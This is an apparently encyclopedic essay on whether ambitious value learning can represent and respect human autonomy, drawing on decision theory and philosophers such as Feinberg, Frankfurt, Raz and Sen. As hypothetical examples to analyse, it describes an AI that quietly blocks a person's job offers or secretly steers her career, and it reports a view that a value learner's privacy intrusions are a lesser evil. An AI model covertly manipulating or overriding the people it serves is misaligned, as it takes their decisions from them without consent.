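# Autonomy and consent in AI value learning

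## Ambitious value learning and the two questions about autonomy

Ambitious value learning is a proposal in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people want. An AI would use human behaviour to infer a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes by how much people care about them, and would then act to maximise the score. *Ambitious Value Learning* (Garriga Alonso, 2019), a notice for a Cambridge reading group, described this as the "traditional" research agenda in AI safety and almost the only solution for anyone who expects AI systems to pursue long-term goals.

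People care about running their own lives, which raises two questions about ambitious value learning. The first is whether a utility function learned from people can represent how much they value this autonomy, and whether an AI that maximised the function would leave them to run their own lives. The second is whether a machine wrongs someone by working out what she values when she does not want it to, regardless of what it does afterwards.

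### Preferences, utility and histories

A preference is a ranking of one thing above another, as when Maria would rather have tea than coffee. A utility function assigns higher numbers to the things she prefers, such as 10 to tea and 4 to coffee. When she knows for certain what each option will give her, only the order of the numbers matters, so 1,000 and 4 would work just as well.

Sizes begin to matter once outcomes are uncertain. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

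EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is the action, o runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(o) is its utility. If a café tosses a coin to decide whether to serve tea or coffee, a visit has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7 for Maria, and she should prefer it to a guaranteed glass of water with a utility of 6.

The usual reason for supposing that a person's preferences fit this formula is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It applies if her preferences over gambles meet four conditions. First, she can compare any two gambles. Second, her preferences never run in a circle. Third, if she ranks one gamble between two others, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one. Fourth, mixing two gambles in the same proportion with the same third gamble never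 reverses her ranking of them. If these conditions hold, there is a utility function such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, and it is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit. The outcomes can be anything from drinks to whole lives.

That freedom is important here because autonomy depends a good deal on how things come about. A history is the whole sequence of events and actions that led to a state. If one person climbs to a summit and another arrives by helicopter, the final state is the same but the histories differ. A utility function defined on final states must assign both cases the same value, while one defined on histories can assign a higher value to the climb.

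The last distinction is between final and instrumental value. Something has final value for a person who wants it for its own sake, as most people want to avoid pain, and instrumental value for a person who wants it for what it brings, as most people want money. (The alignment literature often says "terminal" for "final".) Control over one's own life could have either kind of value or both. A patient who insists on choosing her treatment because she knows her symptoms best has an instrumental reason, which no longer applies if someone else would choose better. Another patient might value making the decision for its own sake, and so want to make it even if her doctor would choose better.

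### Shah's account of the proposal

*What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, presents the idea as a possible solution to what he calls the specification problem, which is to define the behaviour we would want to see from an AI system. Computing that behaviour and getting a real machine to produce it are separate problems. A solution may therefore be impractical, requiring infinite computing power or endless questions to a human being, as long as it determines in principle what the AI should do.

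Shah assumed an AI that maximises the expected utility of an explicit utility function, which may depend on history. Programmers might write the function by hand or the machine might learn it from data, but either way it is an identifiable part of the AI. He did not argue for this picture, but noted that people often justify it by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem or as the natural idealisation of reinforcement learning, which trains a system with numerical rewards. Rewards in practice typically depend only on the current state, so his version is broader, and an argument that autonomy cannot be expressed as a function of the current state alone would not apply to his proposal.

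Ambitious value learning has an AI learn a utility function because writing one by hand looks hopeless. Small errors in a stated goal can lead a capable optimiser to very bad results, and nobody has managed to write down everything that people care about. Machine learning is good at using data to pick one hypothesis out of a vast number. The nearest existing technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain observed behaviour. Much of that work aims at imitation, and an imitator can at best match the person it copies. In ambitious value learning, the utility function is meant to capture what people care about rather than what they manage to achieve, so that an AI better than they are at pursuing it could improve their world more than they could themselves.

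However, a learner must be able to identify people's mistakes to do better than they do. It needs a mistake model, a set of assumptions about when people's behaviour departs from what they value. If the learner assumes that people never make mistakes, the function it infers will rank what they would have done anyway as best.

Shah also assumed that the learner has as much data and computing power as anyone could want, including data on how people react in simulated environments when given false memories of their lives. This assumption removes the practical risks that the AI will act on its utility function before learning has converged, that the function will fail in circumstances unlike those it was learned from, and that the search will get stuck on a mediocre answer. The remaining question of principle is whether a right function exists and whether everything observable about people is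 enough to identify it.

People contradict themselves, which violates the theorem's conditions and leads some critics to deny that humans have a true utility function. In the discussion beneath his essay, Shah proposed getting around this by ranking all possible sequences of actions, choosing the best, and finding a utility function for which that sequence is optimal. Such a function exists if the ranking does. One participant objected that "best" is itself an unexplained value term, and Shah agreed that he was speaking normatively. The construction answers the purely formal objection, but it assumes the ranking that the learner was supposed to discover.

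Another participant pointed out that people with different experiences develop different values, so observing someone across many simulated lives might yield many people's values rather than a single function. Shah suggested starting from the person as she is now, with all her memories, and accepting whatever the learner infers from there. He added that anyone who thinks further experience would turn her into a different person with different values has a reason to reject every scheme in which an AI maximises expected utility, not just ambitious value learning.

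He told readers he would argue that ambitious value learning was difficult and probably the wrong thing to aim for. The essay belongs to a series, *Value Learning*, which, according to its front page, will revisit the arguments for utility functions because of this difficulty.

The alternative in the same literature is narrow value learning, which aims to produce the behaviour people want in a limited domain, with no guarantee about situations far outside it. A system might learn which food Maria likes, or how she wants her letters answered. It might copy her, or it might learn from her judgments of its attempts. The second method can let it outperform her, since people can often judge a performance they could not give. Such a system can also learn instrumental goals, such as keeping Maria's savings safe, without any theory of what she ultimately wants the savings for. Narrow and ambitious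 value learning differ partly in degree. If the domain widens from dinner to a whole life, and then to every possible situation, the narrow learner must produce the behaviour that the ambitious one was meant to define.

The wider family of views is still influential. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes one of the family's main theses as the claim that an AI should maximise the satisfaction of a person's preferences if it is aligned to one person, or of their combined preferences if it is aligned to several. The paper finds assumptions from this family in most approaches to alignment, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgements of its outputs. Systems trained this way need not be ambitious value learners, because they are fitted to judgements about particular outputs, and people can use this training without claiming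 that it recovers everything the judges care about.

### The 2019 exchange

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes autonomy, at its plainest, as governing oneself, or being directed by considerations and desires that belong to one's authentic self and are not simply imposed from outside. At first glance, an AI that works out what is good for people and then brings it about threatens their autonomy.

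In January 2019 alignment researchers argued online over whether the threat is real, in response to a sketch of a robot that would act only with its owner's informed consent. A critic doubted that autonomy needed special treatment. The critic argued that a utility function can include autonomy like any other value, so a successful ambitious value learner should learn it. An AI maximising the resulting function would then respect the autonomy of anyone who cared about it. The critic also asked why anyone should impose autonomy on people who do not care about it.

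This argument is better than it may at first seem, because it gives autonomy whatever weight each person gives it. Anyone who wants a separate safeguard must either argue that the learner would get that weight wrong or explain why people should have more autonomy than they want. The critic made the argument conditional on somebody first solving the general problems of ambitious value learning.

The same critic then raised a difficulty for the other side. Someone could prefer not to have ambitious value learning done on them, but the learner would find this out by learning their values, and by then it would already have gone against that preference.

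The sketch's author accepted this second point in part. He thought a value learner might well invade people's privacy in ways they would not want, because what it learned would help it serve their other values, but he considered this a lesser evil and far from catastrophic. His main concern was the first argument's condition. He thought respect for autonomy, like an AI's readiness to accept correction, was worth building in separately in case the value learning went wrong, since a system that must have people's informed consent has less room to surprise them with the results of optimising something that only looked reasonable. He conceded that if the value learning were right, the extra constraint would only do harm.

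So the two sides disagreed less about a perfect learner than about how far to rely on getting one. The concession is still large, and it may have been made too readily. It assumes that a perfect learner followed by a perfect maximiser would treat people's autonomy as they want it treated, which is what the critic's argument was meant to establish.

### Three premises

The critic's argument moves quickly from "autonomy is a value" to "the AI would respect it". Set out in full, it needs three premises:

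1. Some utility function can represent how much a person values running her own life.
2. A learner can recover that function, or one close enough to it, from what people do and say.
3. An AI that maximises the function it has recovered will respect the person's autonomy.

Each of these could fail while the others hold. Suppose Maria becomes a schoolteacher. In one case, she weighs several offers and takes the job at the school. In another, an AI predicts that teaching would suit her and quietly prevents any other offer from arriving. In both cases, she ends up in the same classroom with the same salary.

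Unlike a function of final states, a function of histories can represent the difference between these two histories, and may give the first 10 and the second 7. But Maria valued having a choice, which involves her option set, meaning all the alternatives open to her, including those she did not take. Whether a history includes those alternatives depends on how it is written.

Learning is harder because the learner sees only Maria's behaviour, not the 10 and the 7. She may take every suggestion her phone makes because she is indifferent to choosing for herself, or because she cares about it a great deal but is tired. Both explanations predict the same behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong argued more generally that observing an agent's behaviour does not settle what it wants when nobody knows how rational it is.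 Asking Maria helps only if the learner believes her. Shah gave the example of people who say they want autonomy and freedom from manipulation, but would have been better off letting an AI argue with them about what they care about. A learner will infer different utility functions from the same data depending on whether its mistake model treats such statements as reliable or discounts them.

If the first two premises hold, the AI has exactly the right numbers. It might then find a third history, in which it secretly steers Maria into a career she would enjoy far more than teaching. This history scores 12 on her own utility function, even with the loss of her choice fully counted, so a maximiser will choose it. The critic can say that the AI has respected her autonomy, since it gave her choice exactly the weight she gives it and found something she values more. If Maria ever found out, she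 might object that the AI had not asked her.

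## What people value when they value their own autonomy

If Maria objected that the AI had not asked her about her career, she could have several complaints. She might mind that the AI made the decision for her, that it had influenced her wishes, that it had ruled out other careers before she saw them, or simply that a machine had the power to do such things to her. People call all of these a loss of autonomy, but each affects what they do and say differently. A learner that looks for a single value called autonomy may therefore measure the wrong concern.

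### The two golems

A 2019 sketch of a consent-seeking robot begins with a thought experiment about a golem, a clay figure brought to life by magic. The golem suffers terribly at every moment but says it wants to keep living. Someone who cares only about happiness has a reason to kill it, while someone who wants others to have what they want for themselves has a reason to spare it. A friend of the author also spared the golem, but because he thought its life was nobody else's business. He added that one could provide a convenient means of suicide.

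To test whether this was a separate reason, the author changed the case to a confused golem. This golem also hates every moment and would prefer to die, but it cannot admit this to itself. It thinks it loves life and would need a very long time to learn otherwise. Killing it would now both satisfy its preference and end its suffering, yet the friend's reason for sparing it still applies. One might talk to the golem about what it wants, but setting out to convince it that it wants to die would reduce its autonomy.

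An ambitious value learner with a good mistake model would infer the golem's underlying preference even if the golem said otherwise, and a maximiser would act on that preference. One could reply that the golem's real preference is the one it would state. Satisfying its preferences would then spare it too, and the example would count only against acting on hidden preferences. Or one could suppose that the golem prefers to decide for itself whether it lives, and add this preference to the others, as the critic in the 2019 exchange would.

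But the golem might have no such preference. Anyone who would still spare it must think it has authority over its own life whether or not it cares about that authority. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, uses a similar distinction from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A morality of humanity concerns how well others' lives go, while a morality of respect limits what we may do to rational agents because they have the authority to direct their own lives, even imprudently. A learner can infer from the golem's preferences how much it values its authority, but not whether others must respect that authority even if the golem doesn't value it.

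Not every creature has this authority. The sketch notes that people take animals to the vet despite their protests and put them down to end their suffering, and it suggests that other principles may apply to creatures that cannot give informed consent. Someone might argue that the confused golem also lacks this authority, because a creature so badly mistaken about itself is not competent to decide.

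### Sovereignty and the right to err

In *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, Feinberg (1983) took phrases like "no one else's business" as signs that most people think of themselves as sovereign over their lives. He noted that autonomy can mean the capacity to govern oneself, the condition of actually doing so, an ideal of character, or the authority to govern oneself. The capacity comes in degrees, while the authority, which he called sovereignty, is absolute within its limits.

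Feinberg modelled personal autonomy on a state's sovereignty over its territory. A person's territory includes her body, and she alone decides what happens there as long as she is capable of deciding. Her consent is necessary and sufficient. A surgeon may not operate without it, and if she and a surgeon agree to an operation that will make her infertile, the state may not forbid it as foolish or wicked. Her territory also includes her privacy, her property and major decisions about how to live, such as which career to enter and whom to marry. Feinberg admitted that the borders are unclear. Following John Stuart Mill, he drew them roughly around decisions that mainly affect the person making them.

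Even a trivial intrusion within the borders of a person's sovereignty infringes it. A foreign fishing boat in a country's waters infringes that country's sovereignty, as a squadron of jets over its capital would, though less seriously. Feinberg therefore advised liberals who accepted compulsory seat belts to draw the borders around critical life decisions, rather than say that a seat-belt law takes away only a little sovereignty. He also insisted on a right to err, including by deciding foolishly and taking big risks, because without it a person would have the final say only when others approved of her decision.

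To learn whether someone values her own autonomy, an AI system has to hold the outcome fixed and vary who decides. Suppose a doctor secretly picks the treatment a patient would have picked herself. If she is angry, and would be just as angry with a doctor who was certain to be right, she values having the final say. Her feelings about her own mistakes are also evidence. Feinberg pointed out that someone can regret a choice without wishing that others had forcibly prevented it. A system that recorded only the regret would wrongly infer that she wanted protection from herself.

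Feinberg also held that sovereignty outweighs every other kind of reason for intervening. A person whose preferences gave sovereignty this priority would not fit the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Say she prefers a large income to a small one, but would accept either to avoid losing the final say over her life, whatever income she was offered for it. The theorem requires that some gamble between the best outcome, a large income with the final say, and the worst, losing the final say, be exactly as good to her as a small income with the final say. No gamble is, because even a tiny chance of losing the final say makes it worse.

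Feinberg's claim restricts what others may do to a person, but leaves her free to make trades. He expected a sovereign person to trade freedom for comfort or contentment whenever she judged it better. She may therefore have an ordinary price for giving up a decision, and an ordinary utility function, and still object if someone takes the decision from her and pays her that price.

### Authenticity

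A person can have the final say and still feel that her decision does not come from her. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) explains this feeling by distinguishing desires of different orders. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a drug, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's desires. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving to understand it, without wanting it to make her take the drug. If she did want the craving to move her to act, she would have what Frankfurt called a second-order volition.

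Frankfurt compared three addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wants a different desire to move him. As Rostbøll explains, this addict can meaningfully say that the force making him take the drug is not his own. The willing addict also craves the drug, but is content for the craving to move him. The third, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, does not care which of his desires wins. All three take the drug, so a learner that observed only this would have no basis for treating them differently.

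The philosopher Gerald Dworkin developed a similar theory, in which autonomy is the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of one's higher-order values. He added a condition of procedural independence, which excludes reflection that manipulation or similar influences have subverted. The condition cannot exclude all outside influence, because family and culture shape everybody's values. According to the entry *Autonomy, ethical* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, autonomy requires only that people can assess their desires and values critically, not that they create them from nothing.

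To detect that someone values authenticity, a learner needs evidence of her attitude to her own desires. An addict who asks friends to hide the drug provides some, though he may only be trying to save money. Watching someone discover where one of her desires came from would provide better evidence. Suppose a woman enjoys collecting watches, then learns that an advertiser planted the interest through years of covert messages. The hobby is affordable and still gives her pleasure. If she wants to lose the interest anyway, she cares about whether her desires are her own.

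Addiction also shows why judging a whole person as autonomous or not can be too coarse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of smokers who are autonomous in general but helpless over their smoking. A learner would need to ask about the authenticity of each desire separately, and might find that someone cares whether her religion and politics are authentically her own but not whether her taste in food is.

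### Options, and powers that nobody uses

Joseph Raz thought that autonomy requires more than a sound mind and freedom from control. Davradou and Wood (2000), in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, list his three conditions as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. Raz illustrated the need for options with a man trapped in a pit for the rest of his life. The man has enough food and nobody interferes with him, but he can only make trivial choices, such as when to eat, when to sleep and which ear to scratch. Raz also imagined a woman on an island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Her choices are far from trivial, but she can never think about anything except survival. An adequate range of options must therefore be varied, with both important and minor choices.

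Raz cared about the course of a whole life. *Becoming partners, retaining autonomy*, an article on precision medicine, follows him in suggesting that medical ethics may be too narrow when it focuses on single acts of informed consent. A learner that examines choices one at a time could also be too narrow. Maria might choose freely at every step while someone else arranged the steps to lead to a classroom.

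Having options is different from having sovereignty. For Feinberg, an option is open when nothing in a person's circumstances would prevent her from taking it or force her to take it. He imagined people dragging a struggling man over the border from a police state into a liberal democracy. The man has far more open options than before, but his rescuers have violated his sovereignty. In the opposite case, an adult who knowingly gives up most of his options for a benefit he prefers keeps his sovereignty.

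To establish that someone values having options for their own sake, a learner would have to see her give something up to keep an alternative she is certain not to take. If there is any chance she will take it, she may be keeping it only in case she changes her mind.

Philip Pettit's account of freedom captures another part of what people want when they want to run their own lives. He considers a person free if nobody has the power to interfere in her choices at will. A slave whose kind master never gives an order is unfree because the master could give one tomorrow. Pettit also discusses Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband indulges her but has legal power over her. Knutzen (2020), in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, notes that Pettit distinguishes this freedom from personal autonomy but suggests that it may help people become autonomous.

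If someone resists a power that she is sure nobody will use, that is evidence that she values this freedom. A tenant who moves because she expects her landlord to evict her is afraid of interference. If she trusts him completely, likes the flat, and still moves to a more expensive one with a lease that her new landlord can't end at will, she objects to the power itself. Such cases are hard to find, because people who object to a power usually also have some doubt about how its holder will behave.

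### The adviser's client and the woman with planted values

Suppose a man hands all his decisions to an adviser. Nobody has pressured him, and he understands what he is doing. He has always found choosing a burden, has thought about this for years, and is glad to be someone who would rather paint than run his affairs. The adviser now picks his home, doctor and investments.

By Frankfurt's and Dworkin's standards, the client's life is authentic because it expresses a desire that he endorses. Whether he keeps his sovereignty depends on the terms. If he can dismiss the adviser at any time, he has delegated his decisions as a state grants home rule to a region, and he keeps the final say without using it. If the arrangement is permanent, he has given up his sovereignty. Feinberg thought a person had the right to do even this, as long as he did it voluntarily. He compared it to Canada voting to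 join the United States. If other countries used threats to stop Canada, they would violate its autonomy even while preserving its independence.

A person can have complete sovereignty over her decisions even if her values are not her own. A woman might choose her work, her friends and her politics without anyone overruling her, but hold ambitions that her uncle gave her when she was young. He used hypnosis and constant deception to make her adopt his own ambitions and firmly approve of them.

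Her case is also a problem for Frankfurt's account. Her second-order volitions match the desires she acts on, because the uncle planted both. If authenticity depended only on how her desires fit together now, she would count as authentic. This is why Dworkin needed a condition about influence, and why several later philosophers, as Mogensen reports, made autonomy depend on the absence of certain kinds of manipulation in a person's past. One version excludes values that she cannot shed and that she acquired in a way that bypassed her control over her own mind. Two people with identical minds could then differ in autonomy because of their histories, which a value learner would need to know.

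The planted values are also hard to detect by asking. If the uncle manipulated her skillfully, the woman will say she is happy with her ambitions even after hearing where they came from. A learner can accept her answer, which lets the manipulation succeed, or discount it, which overrules a competent adult about her own values.

An imaginary case from the philosopher Thomas Hill lies between these two. Hill described a wife who buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants, and is proud to serve him. Knutzen stresses that she is not legally subject to her husband, and reports that philosophers disagree about whether she is autonomous. On Dworkin's view she can be, because she freely chooses to defer, while others think that deferring so much in itself makes her less autonomous. Unlike the adviser's client, she tends, in Hill's description, not to form her own interests and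 values. A learner that inferred a utility function from her choices might mostly recover her husband's preferences and attribute them to her.

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, also separates two concerns about autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say over one's life, and nonalienation, which is close to what this literature calls authenticity, is having a life that fits one's values. The difference affects whether correctly predicting that someone would agree can replace asking her. A good prediction may give her much of what she wants if she cares about nonalienation, but it gives her none of what she wants if she cares about sovereignty, because she has not yet given an answer.

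Knutzen thinks that authenticity is secondary, and that autonomy is mainly the capacity to recognise what truly matters and act on it. If he is right, a learner could not tell how autonomous someone is from her attitudes and their history alone, because it would also need to know what truly matters. But it could still try to learn how much she cares about having the final say or about having values of her own.

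### Whether autonomy is worth having for itself

The critic in the 2019 exchange thought that autonomy was probably a final value, meaning that people value it for its own sake. If people instead value autonomy only for its results, a learned utility function needs no separate entry for it. An entry for health, for example, already covers the benefit of letting patients choose.

Thomas Hurka's *Why Value Autonomy?* (1987) argues that autonomy is valuable for its own sake. Hurka starts from the idea that agency is good in itself, where agency means having an effect on the world and determining facts about it. Suppose one woman chooses teaching from ten possible careers, and another becomes a teacher because she has no alternative. The first has also made it true that she is not a doctor, a carpenter, or any of the other seven, so she is responsible for more facts about her life. Her choice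 realises more agency, and is better for that reason even if teaching was the best of the ten.

Hurka's argument explains why someone might value options that she never takes, but it needs a way to weight them. Otherwise, the man in the pit could increase his agency just by gaining more trivial options, such as another place to scratch. The argument also gives no obvious reason to prefer authentic values to planted ones, because the woman with the planted ambitions determines as many facts as anyone else.

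*The Euthyphro Dilemma, Assisted Dying, and a Virtue Ethics Approach to Autonomy* starts from the same idea of agency but reaches the opposite conclusion about autonomy. It argues that respecting a patient's decisions is valuable as a means, because force, deception and coercion cannot make her agency effective. This holds even when her decision will damage her agency, since overriding her would not make it effective either. The article adds that forcing treatment on a competent adult does enough psychological harm to outweigh the good of saving her life. That last claim is about consequences, so it would be weaker against an intervention the patient never noticed.

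Mill's reasons for leaving people alone were also largely about results. As Feinberg reconstructs them, Mill argued that people usually know their own interests better than outsiders do, and that they develop their judgment only by using it. The first argument would not apply to an adviser who knew Maria better than she knew herself, but the second would, since even a flawless adviser would leave her judgment unexercised. Maria gives choosing her teaching job a 10 and having it arranged for her a 7. She may rate choosing higher because she values it for its own sake, or because of what she expects to gain from the practice.

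Feinberg set out four ways in which autonomy and a person's good might be related:

1. Autonomy matters only as a means to her good.
2. Interference always does her more harm than it prevents, so autonomy and her good never conflict.
3. Autonomy is as basic as her good and takes priority when the two conflict.
4. Autonomy and her good are separate, and one has to weigh them case by case.

Feinberg preferred the third view. He thought Mill had shown that interference is usually self-defeating but could not show that it always is. A utility function with a separate entry for autonomy most naturally expresses the fourth view, which Feinberg rejected as a compromise that would not satisfy a believer in personal sovereignty.

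*Autonomy*, a chapter on bioethics, takes the more cautious position that autonomy might be valuable in itself and is certainly valuable as a means, because autonomous people tend to be good at pursuing their interests and often enjoy doing so. The chapter treats the rights that come with autonomy separately. A patient has the right to refuse a treatment that would help him, or to consent to research that will not benefit him, whether or not autonomy improves his life.

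Some philosophers who accept that autonomy has final value attach conditions to it. Raz held that autonomy is valuable only when people use it in pursuit of the good, a claim that *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* judges too strong. In *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics*, Enoch (2022) assumes, as many others do, that a life is better, other things being equal, for being shaped by the person's own values and choices.

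The most obvious evidence that people value autonomy for its own sake is their reluctance to hand over important choices. *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* disputes this inference. One possible explanation for the reluctance is that people value exercising their rational capacities, but even a slave with no real options can do that. More generally, the article argues that accepting the values behind such explanations does not commit anyone to letting people choose for themselves when they think others would get better results. A refusal to delegate is therefore weak evidence unless the learner knows what the person thought of the alternative. It would be stronger evidence if Maria sincerely believed that an adviser would choose better than she would, expected no benefit from the practice of choosing, and still wanted to decide for herself.

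## Whether a utility function can include having a choice

Maria might want to choose her own job even if an adviser would choose equally well. A utility function can represent this wish only if it gives one number to having the job and another to having chosen it. Whether it can do so depends on what it scores.

### Putting numbers on a ranking

A ranking of a finite set of objects needs to meet only the first two conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to be turned into a utility function. It must be complete, so that the person can compare any two objects, and consistent, so that if she ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, she ranks x at least as high as z. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010), a review of how economists measure freedom, gives a simple method in which each object's utility is the number of objects, itself included, that it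 beats or ties with. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, tea gets 3, coffee 2 and water 1. Infinite sets may need a further condition, which roughly excludes rankings with too many levels to label with real numbers.

The theorem's other two conditions are about mixing gambles, which this result does not involve. The person who would not give up the final say over her life for any income has preferences over gambles that violate the theorem's conditions, but a function can still rank the outcomes she is certain to get. One such function gives each income a score strictly between 0 and 1 and adds 1 if she keeps the final say, so every life in which she keeps it scores higher than every life in which she loses it. These scores misrepresent her preferences only when an AI averages them to choose between gambles.

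Completeness is the more doubtful condition. According to *Decision Theory*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its plausibility depends on what a person has to compare. It is questionable, for example, whether she should be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching sixty. She might be equally unable to rank a dull job she chose against a good one somebody chose for her, but she will still take one of them if she faces a deadline. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen pointed out that people often have to choose before they have finished judging. A learner that treats every choice as a judgment will record a preference the person never formed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests representing incomplete preferences with several numbers, or a range, instead of one number.

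But if the ranking is complete and consistent, the result applies to any set of objects, including jobs, lives and ways of getting a job.

### Ann's job

Ann ends up in job A in both of two cases. In the first, she picks it when job B is also open to her. In the second, A is her only option. She would give up 2 units of pay to have picked it herself.

A function on the set {A, B} gives job A a single number. Ann gets A in both cases, so the function scores them equally, whatever number anyone chooses for A. Now let the function score pairs, each consisting of a job and the option set it came from. If one unit of utility is worth one unit of pay to Ann, her utilities could be:

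u(A, {A, B}) = 10

u(A, {A}) = 8

If she picks A herself and earns 2 units less, her utility is 10 − 2 = 8, the same as if she had full pay but no alternative to A.

A learner that leaves out the option set can misinterpret people's choices. Suppose an agency offers to place Ann in job A on full pay, but she applies to both employers herself and accepts A for 1 unit less. A learner that records only jobs and pay must infer that she dislikes money or that she made a mistake. If its mistake model makes a mistake the more likely explanation, an AI relying on the learner will send her to the agency next time.

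Many learning systems would have this problem because their reward depends only on the current state. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that such rewards cannot express preferences about how things unfold over time, and lists alternatives such as reward machines, which keep track of relevant earlier events. An engineer could also add "picked it herself" to the description of Ann's current state. Either way, the system can assign value to her choice only if it keeps some record of it.

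Describing an outcome by the job and the option set still leaves things out. Foster imagines Jill, a graduate who has just become a teacher, and describes three ways someone might have interfered. Society might have removed most other careers from her options because it thought them unsuitable for women, her village might have pressured her to want what the local chief wanted, or an official might have chosen for her. Foster argues that each of these could change how we judge the outcome, even if Jill would have become a teacher anyway.

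Ann's pairs can represent only the removal of options. If an official picks A for her from {A, B}, the pair is still (A, {A, B}) and still scores 10. To represent her objection to the official choosing for her, the function must also record who chose. It might then score 10 if she chose A and 7 if the official did. To represent an objection to pressure, it must record how she came to want the job.

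### Sen on the act of choosing

Sen calls what people end up with, such as who has which job, a culmination outcome. A comprehensive outcome also includes the process of choosing, and in particular who chose.

His example was a garden party with one especially comfortable chair. A guest would be delighted if her host told her to sit in it, but she will not rush to take it herself. Judged by culmination outcomes, she has passed up the chair she likes best. But she is still maximising over comprehensive outcomes, which include her own part in getting the chair, because she prefers a worse chair to grabbing the best one.

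A utility function on comprehensive outcomes can represent both the guest's preference for someone else to choose and Ann's preference to choose for herself. If someone finds choosing a burden, as the adviser's client did, the function can give choosing a low score. This supports the 2019 critic's claim that a utility function can give autonomy whatever weight each person gives it.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, described a dinner guest who will not take the last apple from a bowl, but will take one if the bowl holds two. Her preference between an apple and nothing reverses when a second apple is added, which looks inconsistent until one knows that she thinks it rude to take the last one. Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms.

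### Options that someone might still take

Sen distinguished the process aspect of freedom, which includes who makes a choice, from the opportunity aspect, which concerns the options. Ann's alternative, job B, belongs to the opportunity aspect. But why should having that option be worth anything to her when she does not take it?

*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) considers people who first choose a menu and later choose one item from it. In ordinary economic models, a menu is worth only as much as its best item. *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver, 2013) gives the example of someone who does not yet know whether she will want steak or salad for dinner. She may want to keep both available, even though she will eat only one.

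Kreps's theorem needs two conditions besides a complete and consistent ranking of menus. One is that a menu is always at least as good as any part of it. The other is that if adding some items to a menu makes it no better, adding them still makes it no better after the menu has grown in other ways. If both conditions hold, the person ranks menus as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. The value of a menu M is:

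V(M) = Σ max U(x, s)

The formula sums over her possible future tastes s. For each taste, it takes the highest value of U(x, s) among the items x on the menu. U(x, s) is how good item x would be for her if she had taste s, weighted by how likely that taste is.

Ann's numbers fit this model. Suppose she could be in one of two moods when she decides. In a practical mood, job A is worth 6 and job B is worth 1. In an adventurous mood, A is worth 2 and B is worth 4. With only A available, her total across the two moods is 6 + 2 = 8. With both available, she can take A in the practical mood and B in the adventurous one, for a total of 6 + 4 = 10. The extra 2 comes entirely from the chance that she will switch to B, so the model produces her numbers without giving any value to choosing itself.

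But Ann was going to end up in job A whatever happened. If she knows this and is never in an adventurous mood, the model gives {A, B} the same value as {A}. It can therefore capture only an option's instrumental value, which is that she might want to take it.

The same model can also make a final value look instrumental. Suppose someone faces ten possible careers and values each open career equally for its own sake, whether or not she would ever take it. Kreps's formula can reproduce her ranking with ten imaginary future tastes. Under each, she wants a different career and no other, so a menu of four careers has a value of 4 and a menu of seven a value of 7. A learner that adopted this explanation would think she was uncertain about what she wanted. If it could predict her tastes perfectly, it would see no loss in closing the nine careers she was not going to take.

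Ahn and Sarver combine people's choices between menus with their later choices from those menus to work out how probable their different future tastes are. If many people like Ann pay to keep B open and none of them ever takes it, uncertainty about future tastes is a poor explanation, unless they all misjudged what they would want.

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, makes a more general point about utility functions. He imagines a woman, Miriam, who values being vaccinated because she values not having the flu. A utility function can give numbers to both, but the numbers cannot record that she values one because of the other. In the same way, 10 and 8 do not reveal why Ann wants B to be available. Her ranking could still provide evidence about the reason if the extra 2 units remained in cases where she was certain that she would never want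 B.

### Counting options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990) asked how to rank option sets by the freedom of choice they offer. They were interested in freedom for its own sake, so they did not assume that more options lead to better results. Their three axioms are:

1. If two sets contain one option each, they offer the same freedom, since neither offers a choice.
2. A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
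3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom, and neither does removing an option that both contain.

The axioms imply that a consistent ranking depends only on the number of options, although they look modest. Take four careers: teacher, doctor, carpenter and pilot. By the first axiom, {teacher} and {carpenter} offer equal freedom. Adding doctor to both shows that {teacher, doctor} equals {carpenter, doctor}. Similarly, {doctor} equals {pilot}, so adding carpenter to both shows that {carpenter, doctor} equals {carpenter, pilot}. So {teacher, doctor} equals {carpenter, pilot}, although they share no career. Repeating the argument shows that all sets of three are equal, then all sets of four, and so on.

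Larger sets must also rank above smaller ones. The second axiom ranks {teacher, doctor} above {teacher}. Adding carpenter to both sets preserves that order, so {teacher, doctor, carpenter} ranks above {teacher, carpenter}, and therefore above every other set of two. Adding more careers gives the same result at every size.

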